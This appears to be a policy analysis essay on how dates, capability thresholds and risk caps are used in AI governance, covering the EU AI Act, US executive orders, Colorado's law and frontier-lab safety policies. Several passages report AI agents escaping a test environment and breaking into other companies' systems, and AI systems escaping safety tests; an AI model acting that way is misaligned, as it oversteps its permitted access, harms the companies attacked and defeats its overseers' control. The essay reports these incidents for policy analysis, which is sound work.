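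An official task force began work in mid-October with 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, and set up a working group on the accord. The task force's leaders warned companies that slow reporting of incidents would "not be tolerated". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

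On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five dates.

| Due | What each company is to do | Can outsiders see whether it has? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or auditor discloses it |
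| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company discloses it |

News reports made the dates sound firmer than they are. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) said that the committees "must" meet by the end of January. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim to" have them meet, so a company could miss the date and still claim to have kept its promise.

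The accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish an assessment, doesn't require the companies to publish the findings, and has no automatic consequence for missing any of its five dates. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor. A month earlier, Desai (2026) had asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may do the work would help her business, but the gap is real, because a company could meet the December date by hiring a friendly consultant on a small contract.

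Some companies will also have little new to do. Anthropic already had an officer in charge of compliance with its safety policy, and a third party reviewed its main procedures every year. Committing to an auditor and an internal team may therefore change less at Anthropic than at SpaceX, whose AI company had just received a failing grade for safety. A count of how many companies met the date would not show this difference.

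None of the dates had passed by 6 December, so there were no results to judge. The companies had four weeks to meet the December dates, which is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor but hardly enough for the auditor to examine a frontier model and the controls around it.

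## Government dates for AI: laws, orders and treaty talks

Companies face no penalty for missing a date in the White House accord, but they can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide sales for breaking the EU's AI Act. The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages over the following years. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications and AI that controls safety features in lifts or medical devices, have detailed duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties.

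| Date | What was due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices start | Met |
| April 2025 | Technical standards for high-risk systems | Replaced with August 2025, then missed again |
| 2 May 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose models | Met late, by ten weeks |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start | Met |
| 2 August 2025 | Member states name the authorities that will enforce the Act | Missed by many |
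| 2 February 2026 | Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk | Missed |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models | Met |
| 2 August 2026 | Companies must mark AI-generated content | Met for new systems, replaced with 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for listed high-risk uses start | Replaced with 2 December 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for AI built into regulated products start | Replaced with 2 August 2028 |

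All four delivery dates, for the standards, the code, the national authorities and the guidelines, passed with work unfinished. Of the six dates on which a duty or power was to start, three held completely and a fourth held for new systems. Someone has to finish writing a standard, whereas a legal duty starts automatically unless legislators pass another law to stop it.

### The rules for general-purpose models

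Independent experts wrote the code of practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants, to explain how makers of general-purpose models could meet their duties. They published it late, on 10 July 2025, but still a little over three weeks before the duties started.

For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, used the time to collect information and discuss compliance with developers, and most of the relevant companies signed the code, according to the Commission. Meta refused to sign. The companies that signed knew when the fines would begin, which may have been enough to get them started. Without the dates the code would probably have appeared later, since the experts were working towards the start of the duties and finished just before it.

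The Commission gained the power to fine AI developers on schedule in August 2026. It can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the delay to the high-risk rules did not directly affect these powers. It also cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

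The first test of the powers came quickly. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, though lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as this month. If the powers had started a year later, the Commission could have asked questions in October but could not have threatened a fine.

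### Waiting for the standards

The high-risk duties are written in general terms. For example, a system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act does not specify how accurate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the law presumes that a company following them has complied. A company may ignore the standards, but then it has to work out for itself what the law requires and persuade a regulator that it got this right.

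The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, before the Act passed. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The first standard, on how companies should manage quality, came out in October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline. The rest were still in development.

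Neither body lost anything by being late. Many of the experts who draft such standards also work for companies that will have to follow them, and those companies gained time from each delay. Under the American waste law of 1984, by contrast, a late rule would have hurt the companies that preferred delay. The AI Act allowed the Commission to write substitute specifications if the standards were late, but the Commission had not done so.

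More than 40 companies anticipated the problem and asked for a two-year pause in the summer of 2025. A Commission spokesman ruled it out that July, saying "There is no pause," but the Commission proposed a pause in November.

### A condition or a fixed date

The European Commission first proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards. Under its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, the duties would start after the Commission formally confirmed that standards or other help, such as its own guidelines, were available. According to Niestadt's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they would start six months after the confirmation for the uses listed in the Act and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the confirmation never came, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August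 2028, respectively.

The governments and the Parliament both rejected the condition and kept the final dates. The Parliament's committees voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty" (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*), and the full chamber agreed by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Denmark and Ireland backed definite dates in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had also asked whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty.

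Industry groups disagreed about the start date. An association of small firms and two telecoms groups wanted it tied to the standards, and the telecoms groups asked for a full year between the standards and the start. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for the fixed dates. These were the latest dates the Commission's plan allowed, so large companies could choose certainty without losing any preparation time.

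Dropping the condition probably sacrificed very little. It would have made a difference only if the Commission had confirmed that everything was ready before 2 June 2027 for the listed uses, or before 2 August 2027 for products. With one standard published by October 2026, an early start looked unlikely. The condition would also have given opponents of the rules a reason to delay the standards, and made the Commission's decision about readiness a target for lobbying. With a fixed date, nobody gains by delaying the standards unless they expect the EU to extend the date again.

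The standards could still be late, because the fixed date does not oblige anyone to finish them. Denmark wanted the Commission's guidance at least six months before the rules apply, but the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only calls for the Commission to ensure that help for companies is in place "in due time". If the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, the EU will face the same choice as in 2026.

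### For and against the delay

Supporters of the delay had practical reasons. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an independent body before sale, and too few countries had appointed such bodies. Many countries also had no authority yet to answer questions or enforce the rules. Companies would have spent money complying with their best guess at the requirements, then spent more once the standards arrived. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, which is small for a market of 450 million people.

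Opponents of a delay thought people would lose protection just as AI was spreading into hiring, lending and policing. The EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep any delay short, according to *EDPB*, a summary by the Croatian regulator AZOP. The authorities also objected to the Act's exemption for systems already on the market, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

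The exemption prolongs the effect of the sixteen-month delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that system indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in 2027 may therefore escape rules that would have applied to it under the original timetable. Software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption, but the rule also gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

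The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical, so nobody officially weighed these losses against the savings. Raposo (2026) also criticised the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, but because she thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and the EU postponed them without fixing them.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies could learn from this that waiting was the right choice, since those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than the law required. The extension is easier to excuse than an unexplained one because anyone could check that the standards were missing. But the EU institutions were partly responsible for the standards being late, and they had ruled out a pause a year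 earlier.

The original date was still useful. It led governments to appoint authorities and companies to begin preparing, and it set the timetable for the standards, though these were late. As the date approached, it also forced the Parliament and the governments to agree on an amendment within about eight months, which is fast for EU legislation.

### Biden's order and its hundred tasks

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that set deadlines, counted in days, for federal agencies to complete many tasks, including the DNA-screening framework. Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 requirements for more than 50 federal bodies. Most of the requirements with deadlines were due within a year.

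| Due | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2024 (90 days) | Make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests | The Commerce Department began asking for reports; it proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finished it |
| 28 March 2024 (150 days) | Set rules for agencies' own use of AI | Issued that day |
| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Publish a framework for screening DNA orders | Published two days late |
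| 26 July 2024 (270 days) | Publish guidance on managing the risks of generative AI | Published that day |

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due so far, more than 100 in all, on schedule. That is a hit rate of 100%, or slightly lower if a two-day delay counts as a miss. The White House was assessing its own work, but Congress's auditor separately checked 13 of the tasks, on management and hiring, and found that agencies had carried out all of them.

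Agencies meet only about 47% of the deadlines that Congress sets, a much lower rate than for the White House's AI tasks. One reason is that the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies if they are late, while Congress can do little. White House staff had also worked out the tasks with the agencies beforehand, much as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration helped choose its dates for the chromium rule.

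The tasks were also easier. Most required a report, a plan or guidance, and few required a final rule with the force of law. Some only required an agency to start work. For example, the standards agency NIST could meet its 180-day deadline by starting to work with industry on the DNA-screening standards, even if it hadn't produced any.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and any unfinished tasks lapsed. But much of what the agencies had built lasted. NIST's guidance stayed in use, agencies kept their chief AI officers, and the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up days after the order, continued under a new name. Some of this would have happened anyway, as NIST had already published general guidance on AI risk in January 2023. The short deadlines ensured that most of the work was finished before the next president could cancel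 it, but the reporting rule, which had to go through public comment, was not finished in time.

Trump also set deadlines by executive order. Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, he gave his staff 180 days to write an AI action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise Biden's rules for agencies. His staff published the plan one day late, and the budget office finished the revised rules about ten days late.

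### Colorado moves its date twice

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. Companies that used AI in important decisions about jobs, loans or housing would have to assess their systems for discrimination and take reasonable care to avoid it. The law was to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before then.

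Colorado's legislators tried to change the state's AI law in the spring of 2025 but could not agree on how. That August, Governor Polis called them back for a special session, mainly to close a budget gap. They again failed to agree on the law's substance but moved its start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, weeks before that date, they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law relies mostly on telling people when AI has influenced a decision and letting them challenge the result.

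Colorado has replaced its target date twice, delaying it by eleven months in total so far, and has also scaled back the goal, as with the EU's 2035 rule for cars. Each approaching date did prompt a vote shortly before it arrived. But when legislators ran short of time, they chose the only option they could all accept, which the first time was a later date. Each postponement also gave opponents another session in which to lobby. The federal government joined the opposition in December 2025, when Trump signed an order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's.

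If Colorado had kept the first date, companies would have had to follow a law that even its supporters wanted to fix. The delays certainly led to a weaker law, which may also be a better one. Colorado has not yet enforced either version.

### Autonomous weapons by 2026

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under a 1980s treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that work without human control.

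There was more activity after the date was set than in the previous nine years. That November the treaty's members told their expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement, preferably by the end of 2025, and to report to a conference in 2026. The group produced a draft text and kept revising it. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it passed another by 166 to 3. In September 2025, 42 countries declared that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from.

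Drones had become a central weapon in Ukraine and campaigners had been pressing for a treaty for a decade, so Guterres's date was not the only cause. But the 2026 conference gave the drafters a date to work towards, and without it they probably would not have had a text to argue over by then.

The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a treaty or a decision to negotiate one. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening formal negotiations but failed. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, given Guterres's hopes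 for a binding deal in 2026.

The 2026 target was replaced with 2028, and the new goal is smaller because governments could meet it by finishing a non-binding text. Their task is to elaborate the text, which they could do for two years while still disagreeing about its purpose. A mandate to negotiate would have committed them to seek an agreement.

Supporters of a treaty could leave Geneva, as supporters of the nuclear test ban and opponents of landmines did. In October 1996, after the treaty on conventional weapons had produced only weak rules on mines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. He had no treaty text and had not consulted most of his allies, but 122 countries signed that December.

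The landmine date worked partly because countries that opposed a ban could not veto it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but the ban still helped to reduce the use and trade of mines for many years. Their absence would weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons more, because they are among the leading developers of the technology.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures, along with over 70 organisations, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. These would be uses or behaviours that no country would allow, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission or controlling nuclear weapons. The campaigners wanted the agreement to be operating and enforceable by the same deadline.

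With 25 days left, governments had not opened negotiations on such an agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the date. No government had accepted it, so none will have broken a promise. Unlike Axworthy, the signatories could not invite anyone to sign a treaty. Their date helped get the idea into the news, but it is hard to identify a draft, vote or institution that came earlier because of it.

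The closest thing to progress came in September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems escaped safety tests and broke into real systems, and these incidents probably did more to prompt the statement than the campaigners' date did.

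Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. The Antarctic ozone hole and the West African Ebola epidemic both prompted governments to make that kind of progress. But no one can schedule a crisis, and a government that has no draft ready when one comes may agree to poor rules.

### A framework within a year

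Three days after the Geneva talks ended, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, so that humanity keeps control of the technology. The target falls in November 2027, so it is too early to classify.

The UN already has some of the necessary institutions. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting for governments on its governance. Both came out of an agreement reached in 2024, so they aren't a result of the new deadline, but it may give them something to work on.

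Guterres will not be in office to press for the result, since his term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities. NASA kept Kennedy's date after his death, but by then it had a budget and tens of thousands of staff. The new framework has neither, and no government has yet taken responsibility for writing it. Britain might take this on. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies, which runs through 2027. G20 talks would also include most of the countries missing from the September statement.

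## When to use a date, a capability threshold or both for AI safety

Whoever writes the framework that Guterres wants by November 2027 will have to decide when its safeguards start. They could set a date, or they could write an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition occurs, usually that AI systems reach a capability threshold. They could also cap the risk each company may create and let companies work out how to stay under it.

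| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | When the safeguard must be ready | How capable AI will be by then | Each company hires an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| If-then commitment | The level of ability that calls for the safeguard | When AI will reach that level, and whether anyone will notice | Stronger protection against theft once a model can help make a biological weapon |
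| Risk cap | How much danger a company may create | How long development will take, and whether anyone can measure the danger | At most a 1% chance of catastrophe per month |

If-then commitments have had at least one clear success. Anthropic built its 2023 safety policy on them. The policy required stricter protections against misuse and theft if a model could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic developed software that screens users' requests and the model's answers, and switched on the stricter protections in May 2025. But it had described in detail only the safeguards for models slightly better than the ones it already had, and left the later levels largely undefined because nobody knew what those models would be able to do.

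### How safe is a date?

Suppose a government orders companies to have a safeguard ready in six months, and forecasters give the dangerous capability it guards against a 50% chance of arriving within 24 months. If the chance of arrival is the same every month, the chance that the capability arrives within t months is 1 − 2^(−t/24). The capability then has a 16% chance of arriving before the safeguard if companies meet the deadline, and a 29% chance if they finish six months late. The EU recently postponed its rules for high-risk AI by sixteen months, and a delay that long would raise the chance to 47%.

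| Median wait for the dangerous ability | Safeguard ready in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 24 months | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| 12 months | 16% | 29% | 50% |

A constant monthly chance is a cautious assumption. If progress followed a steady trend and the capability were expected in about 24 months, with a standard deviation of six months, the chance that it would arrive within six months would be only about 0.1%, and within twelve months about 2%. So a date is much safer when people can forecast the capability well.

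Recent AI forecasts have not been very stable. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reported in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the forecasters who wrote it now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. Before that update, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). In the table, shortening the wait from five years to two more than doubles the risk that the capability arrives before a safeguard due in twelve months, from 13% to 29%. A regulator who had fixed the date under the old forecast would need a quick way to bring it forward, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol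 had. The forecasts may also move later, and companies would then argue that the date was premature.

A date still has one large advantage, which is that nobody has to test a model to know whether it has passed.

### How much warning a threshold gives

An if-then commitment does not depend on a forecast of when the danger will come, but it does need a margin between the warning level and the dangerous level. Within that margin, the company has to notice that a model has reached the warning level and put the safeguard in place. If noticing takes three months and putting the safeguard in place takes twelve, progress from the warning level to the dangerous level has to take more than 15 months.

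The people who set a warning level can choose how much capability separates it from the dangerous level, but how many months that gap lasts depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a safeguard takes 15 months to build, and they set the warning level 18 months below the dangerous one at the pace they have observed, which leaves three months to spare. If progress speeds up by 20%, models cross the gap in 15 months, leaving no time to spare. If the pace doubles, they cross it in nine months and the safeguard is six months late.

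METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times the old pace, the safeguard in the example would be about a month late, and at three times it would be nine months late.

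Testing can also be too slow. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, and reported that stronger models are available before such studies end. In 2024 it also decided to test its models every six months instead of every three, which could delay detection by up to three more months, the whole margin in the example.

A lower warning level would give more time, but it would also trigger safeguards earlier than necessary, and companies would complain about false alarms. The alternative is to do some of the work before the warning, which shortens the lead time.

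### Arguments over whether a model has crossed the line

Companies often can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong enough to show that it was high. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

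The clearest example is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Until February 2026, a model would reach the next level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this with a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had changed the definition again by 8 July. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is now met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause.

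The available tests did little to settle the matter. By the time of Anthropic's first risk report, in February, its models were already scoring near the top of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys, and that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D abilities are getting harder to measure.

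Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

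Both sides were arguing about a difference much smaller than the error in the estimate. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3, so no test could show whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03, though only one of those would count as crossing the threshold.

Anthropic then changed its position within days. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though it called that judgement uncertain. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements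 can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

The wording "observe or expect" helps with the timing problem, because a company that acts on an expectation does not lose months detecting the capability first. But it requires the forecasts that a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's forecast properly, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

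It is also unclear how much the announcement changed. Under version 3.0, the company's only firm duty at this threshold was to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Declaring the threshold met could no longer lead to a pause, which may be why the company could do so this readily.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training.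 OpenAI therefore paused after a visible accident, without saying whether its written policy required it to.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

The July breach also drew attention to "pacing", which means deliberately controlling how fast companies develop the most advanced AI. Each company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but none wants to go first. On 28 July, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they named no date or threshold.

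The following month AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to do it.

| Option | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | All computing power serves customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later, and engineers would still find efficiencies |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth least |
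| Limit the AI used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Each company stays below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | Assessors have to make subjective judgements, and companies will put pressure on them |

The group prefers the cap in principle, because a company could meet it by using safer methods or by slowing down. But it suggests starting with the simpler options, since a cap requires trained assessors with the same access as employees. It also concedes that 1% is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

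The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed something closer to an if-then commitment. IFP wants the government's AI testing centre to write guidelines in advance, with thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated AI research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research, defences against AI misuse, or products for customers. IFP doesn't think current evidence justifies a slowdown, and it says nobody needs to follow the guidelines exactly because most of their value lies in the planning. That makes them easy to adopt, but a company that crossed a threshold would face no automatic consequences.

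Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists principles for a US law, including outside evaluators working inside the companies and speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. This would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas most if-then commitments require no action until someone shows that a model is dangerous.

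The proposal needs a measure of capability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because that can make a model far more capable without improving its score.

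Kaplan's figures are also evidence against using the amount of computation in training, the measure governments have used most. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order set its threshold for reporting to the government at that level, so it would have missed these models.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

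A government that caps risk will also worry about how long the cap delays its own companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies whether a government can promise to limit both the risk and the delay. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it between customers (45%), research on stronger models (50%) and safety research (5%).

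The danger in the model is that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Some of it comes from having a powerful model in use, which adds risk every month. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model, which adds the same risk whether the company advances quickly or slowly. Safety research reduces both:

monthly hazard = (hazard of using the current model + hazard of advancing) × e^(−S)

The hazard halves whenever S, the stock of safety knowledge, rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At 2.82 a month, catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average.

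The regulator promises a ceiling, under which the total hazard from three companies never exceeds 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each company. It also promises a deadline, under which no milestone arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The limit is 12 months because a foreign rival could catch up in about that time.

Without any safety knowledge, using the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. The company would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to get under the ceiling. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 the deadline allows, so the two promises look compatible.

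The 2.9 months, however, rests on a guess about how productive safety research is. If the research is half as productive, the job takes 34 months and no schedule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The break-even point is 57% of the assumed productivity (17.2 divided by 30). A regulator who can't rule out a lower figure therefore can't guarantee both, whatever rule they choose.

Reaching 57% isn't enough, because the company must also build the models. Gan shows that one plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. In this plan, the company spends the first 12 months only on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original path a year late with 12.5% of that power instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the assumed productivity. Customers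 get nothing for 30 months, which loses 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed productivity, a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research loses 4.1% and also leaves a risk of about 8%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any plan would work.

These numbers depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the year of lead from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and says they are not estimates. He also cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the risk much lower, at 5% to 10%, though over a different period. A lower starting risk does not affect the 57% and 69% if the ceiling falls in proportion. But if half of what safety researchers learn stops being useful as models improve, the plan requires more productive research than Gan assumed. He also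 assumes that the company obeys and that someone can measure the monthly hazard, which is the hardest part of any risk cap.

Gan also finds that if a company ran right at the monthly ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, so a cap that sounds strict may allow a great deal of risk in total. Another of Gan's findings is that rules that fix how companies use their computing power make the delay predictable but not the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because a slower company spends longer with each dangerous model.

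### Combining the rules

Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well enough to enforce a cap, which leaves dates and thresholds. Dates are better for building what people need before they can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as reliable tests and auditors with access to the models. These take a long time to build and are useful even if the danger comes late. They also cost companies less than a pause would, so companies have less reason to fight for an extension than carmakers had when they faced a ban on selling cars.

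Anthropic has since provided a small example by meeting one of the harder goals on its roadmap, which was to build an automated system for attacking its own safeguards that does at least as well as all its outside testers combined. The goal was due by 1 January 2027, and the company had been only moderately confident of meeting it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, twelve weeks early, after comparing the system with the outside testers' results from April to September.

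Capability thresholds work better than dates for restrictions, such as a ban on training or releasing a stronger model. Restrictions are expensive, and if one took effect on a fixed date before any danger had appeared, its opponents would have a good case for postponing it.

Work done early to meet a date also makes a threshold safer. In the earlier example, when the pace of progress doubled, models crossed the gap in nine months, but companies needed 15 months to respond. If a dated rule had required companies to finish eight of the safeguard's twelve months of work in advance and to run their tests every month, they would have needed only about five months. They would have been in time even if progress had tripled and models had crossed the gap in six months.

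A government could also require a safeguard by a date or at a capability threshold, whichever comes first. The next table assumes a date in month 12 and the prepared company described above, which needs five months after a warning.

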